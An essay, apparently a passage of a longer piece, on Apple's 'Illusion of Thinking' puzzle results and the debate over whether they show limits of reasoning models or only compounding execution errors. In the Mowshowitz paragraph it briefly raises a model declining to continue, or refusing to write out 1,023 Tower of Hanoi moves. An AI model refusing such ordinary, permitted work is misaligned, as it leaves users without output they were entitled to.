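Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling, but errors can still compound because the token a model rates most likely can be wrong. Repeated runs at temperature zero also add very little information, since each size of Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position and the same prompt should get much the same reply every time. A single failure at 8 disks is the most likely outcome for a model that succeeds there less than one time in five.

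The Blocks World result is odder. At temperature zero, R1 collapsed at 4 blocks, but with ordinary sampling it solved 44.1% at that size and did not collapse until 30. The researchers say sampling delays the collapse "slightly" in these two puzzles, which understates the difference between 4 blocks and 30. A gap that large raises the question of whether results at temperature zero fairly represent what the model can do.

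In Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes made their first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with 10. This is only weak evidence against a constant error rate. At one mistake in 150 moves, more than a quarter of runs would go wrong within 50 moves and about half would get past 100, whatever the number of disks. The typical position of the first mistake is stronger evidence. It was around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks and around move 100 with 10, a bigger gap than a constant rate would produce, though these figures are rough.

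Short puzzles provide much stronger evidence that something other than length makes some moves hard. At R1's error rate in Tower of Hanoi, a model would complete 11 moves without a mistake 93% of the time and 24 moves 85% of the time. But Claude failed River Crossing at 11 moves, and accuracy on Checker Jumping collapsed at four checkers a side, which takes 24 moves. A model would have to get about one move in four wrong for its success rate on an 11-move puzzle to fall below 5%.

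Lawsen's paper suggests that the difference between the puzzles might be that every move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas River Crossing requires searching for a safe sequence. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such comparisons apply to very large puzzles, and that River Crossing with three pairs has far fewer possible sequences to search than Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. The number of sequences would matter if the models were solving Tower of Hanoi by searching, but a model that follows the standard method doesn't search.

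Error compounding is therefore a good explanation for the sharp drop in Tower of Hanoi, but it doesn't explain the failures on the other puzzles well. It also doesn't fully excuse the models' performance, since one mistake in 150 is a bad rate for such a simple procedure.

### Handing over the wrong recipe

Error compounding also fits Apple's finding that giving models the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help, since providing a method they had already learned wouldn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out.

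Shojaee and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that the finding might be specific to Tower of Hanoi because its algorithm is so famous. They repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar and needs fewer moves. They expected that supplying the algorithm would clearly help there if the objection were right. It did not help, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as it had without the algorithm.

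"The Illusion of Thinking" supplied algorithms for both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but the second is much less helpful. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm generates the correct moves one after another. The Checker Jumping algorithm is a trial-and-error search that tries each legal move along the board, continues from the new position, and backs up whenever the checkers get stuck. It eventually finds a solution, but it never specifies which move is right. A model that follows it on paper has to keep track of everything it has tried and undo its failures, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle unaided.

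A direct recipe exists. At any moment at most one red checker and one blue checker can move, so it is enough to know which colour goes next. With four checkers a side, the order is:

1. Red once, blue twice, red three times.
2. Blue four times, red four times, blue four times.
3. Red three times, blue twice, red once.

That takes 24 moves and no searching. If the models had failed with this in the prompt, it would have been strong evidence that they can't follow instructions. But the prompt gave them a search algorithm, so their failure shows only that they are bad at carrying out a search by hand, which is much less surprising.

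Shin also noticed that the prompt told the models they "can" use the algorithm, so they were free to ignore it. The published results don't show whether the models tried to follow it, but reading the transcripts would.

### Asking for a program

For his paper, Lawsen also asked models to write a function in Lua, a programming language, that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The paper reports "very high accuracy", with replies of under 5,000 tokens. A full list of moves would have taken more than 300,000.

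This claim rests on very little data. According to a footnote, the budget was too small to run enough trials for a statistically strong result, and the paper gives neither the number of trials nor a success rate. The paper describes its models as the same ones Apple had tested, but Apple tested only one of the four it names, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other three are Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

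The result is still easy to believe. The standard program is a few lines long and is the same for 3 disks as for 15, so adding disks doesn't make it harder to write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* appears on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and discussing research, where one reader objected that a function describes a process without performing it. Another reader and Sukhareva argued, much as RugnirViking did on Hacker News, that the models had probably seen the code before.

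At most, the experiment confirms what Apple's own transcripts had already suggested, that a model can know the method for Tower of Hanoi and still fail to list the moves. Leaving aside the wider argument about tools, it would have been more interesting to ask for a program that solves River Crossing with five pairs and three seats, a test Lawsen's paper does not report. That program would have to search for a solution, and a few well-known lines written for another puzzle would not be enough.

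## Did the results count against AGI arriving soon?

Gary Marcus made the fullest case that they did. His argument in "A Knockout Blow for LLMs?", the essay that Communications of the ACM republished, runs roughly as follows:

1. Neural networks generalise well to problems like those in their training data and break down on problems unlike them.
2. Reasoning models were supposed to fix this, after training ever larger models on more text had begun to disappoint.
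3. Reasoning models still fail at Tower of Hanoi, which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon solved with a program in 1957.
4. So large language models are not a "direct route" to AGI.

Marcus had been making the first of these points since 1998, when he showed that the neural networks of the time failed on simple problems outside their training data. Besides Apple's results, he also had evidence from LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark designed to resist contamination, which he cited in "Five quick updates". Mid-2025 models solved none of its hard problems.

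Marcus thought the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI were "truly remote", but he left open the possibility that other kinds of neural network might get there, especially ones that work well with symbols. To conclude that AGI is far off, one must also assume that nobody will soon find another way to build it, or a way to make up for what language models lack.

### The concession about people

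Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, but says that is why we invented computers. He wants AGI to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, so in his view human lapses don't excuse a system that fails to carry the one. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he accuses AI's defenders of a "bait and switch" for promising AGI that will revolutionise the world, then asking for credit because humans also make errors.

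This answer saves the argument by using a stricter definition of AGI. If AGI means matching people across most intellectual tasks, a machine with human failings could qualify. Marcus's definition requires more, but a language model that writes a program and runs it looks a lot like the combination he is asking for. He partly accepts this. When critics pointed out that models could solve the puzzles with code, he called it "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", meaning systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and programs. He added that such systems were not yet reliable or general, and that downloading known code helps little with a new problem.

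He had a better answer to people who expected bigger models to do better. He wrote that they might, but nobody can tell in advance how big is big enough. A model that solves the puzzle with 6 disks seems to have mastered it but then fails with 8, so users would have to test everything all the time. This is a good reason not to trust a model with unfamiliar work, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since newer models may keep solving larger puzzles before they fail.

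### Which steps the critics rejected

Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, objected to inferring a lasting limit from a present failure. He saw Apple's paper as the latest entry in 60 years of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks. Typically, somebody builds a toy problem, shows that current networks can't solve it, and concludes that something basic is missing. But in 2020 GPT-3 could barely do two-digit arithmetic, and by 2025 its successors could often complete software tasks that take a person an hour. This record is a good reason to distrust new claims of this kind, though it can't show that every limit will be overcome. Chan said that a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend could persuade him that a limit was fundamental.

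Chan also rejected Marcus's unstated assumption that the language model should be judged by itself, since even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter and web access. The Decoder quoted Chan's reply to the claim that a bare model can't do generalised reasoning: "an LLM with a simple code interpreter definitely can". He also thought it was a mistake to treat real reasoning and memorisation as the only two options. People catch balls using learned shortcuts, without solving equations, so what matters is how far a model's shortcuts carry over to new problems.

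One of Chan's own observations supports Marcus's argument that neural networks struggle away from their training data. Models seemed to do much better at River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used a familiar name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of referring to actors and agents. Chan took this as a sign that the models were partly remembering a solution.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to what people inferred from the models' failure at Tower of Hanoi. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* (2025), he accepted that the work seemed fine within its limits, but thought its presentation was misleading. He didn't blame journalists, because their coverage matched the abstract. He mainly argued that a model's failure in one test doesn't show that it can't do the task, since it may not have enough tokens or may decline to continue. He said he would himself refuse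 to solve a tower of more than three disks in his head, although he could.

Mowshowitz is right about the logic, and he allows that a failure is still evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model fails. An illegal move a fifth of the way through an 8-disk puzzle is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a refusal to write out 1,023 moves, which is weak evidence.

He also quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who predicted that o3 and o4-mini would come close to solving most of the puzzles that fit within the token limit. This is more useful than the claim that "models can reason" because people can check it. The early signs were poor, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model of about the same age, still failed at 8 or more disks in the Spanish retest.

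The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post about "Seven replies", disputed none of Marcus's premises. He cared only whether language models have "useful applications today", not whether they are the road to AGI. He found them useful whether or not they could solve Tower of Hanoi. Marcus answered that some usefulness doesn't stop him from addressing "rampant but misguided claims of imminent AGI". Both positions are reasonable and they don't conflict, since Willison's has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

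### Longer runs without tools

Apple tested unaided models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, later measured how long a task such models can complete when they don't have to plan it. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words, then a list of words whose numbers it had to add up. The model had a complete plan and all the knowledge it needed, so any failure came from carrying out the plan. The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time.

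| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The error rates come from a rough calculation that assumes every step has the same chance of a mistake and no mistakes are corrected. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its success rate falls to s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets through 69 steps half the time, and at 99.9% it gets through 693. An improvement that barely shows on a test of short questions can therefore make a model useful for jobs ten times as long.

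Sinha and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3 could complete only a handful of steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100. The intermediate steps, whatever they are, help a lot. The test is easier than Tower of Hanoi, though, because a model can add numbers in any order and combine subtotals, whereas each move in Tower of Hanoi depends on where the last one left the disks.

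In *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026), Raju and Netrapalli suggest that such failures can be explained without a collapse of reasoning. In their account, a model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant earlier tokens, is always slightly off. These small errors build up over a long task, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, the amount of noise and the number of plausible wrong tokens.

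They tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi. It fitted many of the results well, and better than assuming a constant, independent chance of error per token, but it failed completely in one case. The good fit shows that noise can cause a steep drop in accuracy even when a model is following a sound method, though it doesn't prove that attention causes the errors.

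### Apple's puzzles on newer models

Newer models still fail when the puzzles get big enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, including three from Apple's paper. It reports high accuracy on small puzzles and abrupt drops, often of more than 50%, beyond a certain size. Getting better at one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others, which fits Marcus's view of generalisation.

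Their case that the models rely on brittle shortcuts is weaker. They expected accuracy to fall gradually if the models were really reasoning, and abruptly if they were matching patterns. But they also give a formula for Tower of Hanoi in which compounding errors produce a sharp collapse. If a small, constant error rate is enough to cause the collapse, then the collapse isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

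Models have done better at block-stacking. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro, often with the help of thinking tokens, succeed on block-stacking tasks closely related to Apple's Blocks World.

### Splitting the work into single moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small standard model. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because those were wrong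 more often.

Voting greatly reduces errors if the mistakes are independent. Suppose each reply is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong replies agree with each other. The right answer is then the first to lead by k votes with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). If one reply in 1,000 is wrong and the required lead is three votes, the system chooses a wrong move about once in a billion steps. It would finish the 20-disk puzzle 99.9% of the time. Without voting, a run with the same error rate would essentially never finish.

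This is evidence about a system rather than an unaided model. The researchers supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program counted the votes and gave the next call the position that the model had written down. Still, it undermines the idea that nothing built on language models can carry out long, exact procedures.

Checker Jumping turned out to be harder to fix. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, whose affiliations are Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, also asked for one move at a time and allowed no tools. They gave the models a direct rule for choosing a safe move, which is much more helpful than the trial-and-error search in Apple's original prompt. GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort, produced a strange pattern:

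| Checkers a side | Moves | Success with voting | Success with voting and lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The model was almost always right on most moves but usually wrong on a few. On the hardest moves, it typically miscounted a long row of identical checkers and wrote one too many. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the replies share. So whenever the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model write out eight moves at a time from both the current position and the previous one, then took a vote on the move where the predictions overlapped. For 17 checkers a side, they also had to enlarge the first round of voting.

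In Apple's tests, accuracy on this puzzle had collapsed at four pieces a side. The newer model had an advantage in this comparison because it had a better recipe and a lot of supporting software. But most of the remaining mistakes were errors in copying out the board, and different models got stuck at different moves, so the puzzle itself doesn't seem to contain a barrier that stops all of them.

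### With and without code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) gives the cleanest comparison of the same models with and without tools. In its test problem, a hidden formula turns a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. Each term in the formula switches on when certain digits are all 1, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 worked examples, and has to find the next term. The researchers generated the formulas at random, so no model could have memorised them. A random guess is right one time in 220.

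They gave this problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8:

| Terms already known | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors cut short four more of Sol's attempts with code. Without tools, models more than a year newer than those Apple tested still collapsed almost to the level of guessing. A model that used all 32 examples would have to evaluate about 4,000 terms at the largest size, so the failures could again be slips in a long calculation.

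When the models were allowed to use code, they had to write a program for a problem that isn't in any textbook. They passed this test, which is close to the one that RugnirViking's objection on Hacker News called for. Running the program mattered more than having it. When Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models see a working program but not run it, both did about as badly as guessing.

Marcus could say this result shows that the neural network needed symbolic help, while Chan could say it shows that the system as a whole solved the problem. Chan's reading is more relevant to when AGI will arrive, because AI developers are free to include a code interpreter in their systems.

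### How Marcus's expectations have aged

In the Communications of the ACM essay, Marcus expected language models to remain useful for at least the next decade, especially in coding, brainstorming and writing. In "Five quick updates", he approvingly quoted an engineer who called them "decent solvers of already solved problems". That description now looks wrong. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a manuscript with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move and is one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Koplow and colleagues mention the result as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to go beyond their training data. A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, so the result is much stronger evidence about generalisation than the Apple paper's four puzzles, though it is little guide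 to how often such attempts fail.

Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. In tests by Pushkin and Abbé, GPT-5.2 with voting solved Checker Jumping every time with 14 checkers a side and never with 15. Someone who had tried it only with 14 would have had no warning that it would fail with 15, which is the kind of "crapshoot" Marcus described. Such failures would delay AGI only if they were hard to fix, and lookahead fixed this one completely.
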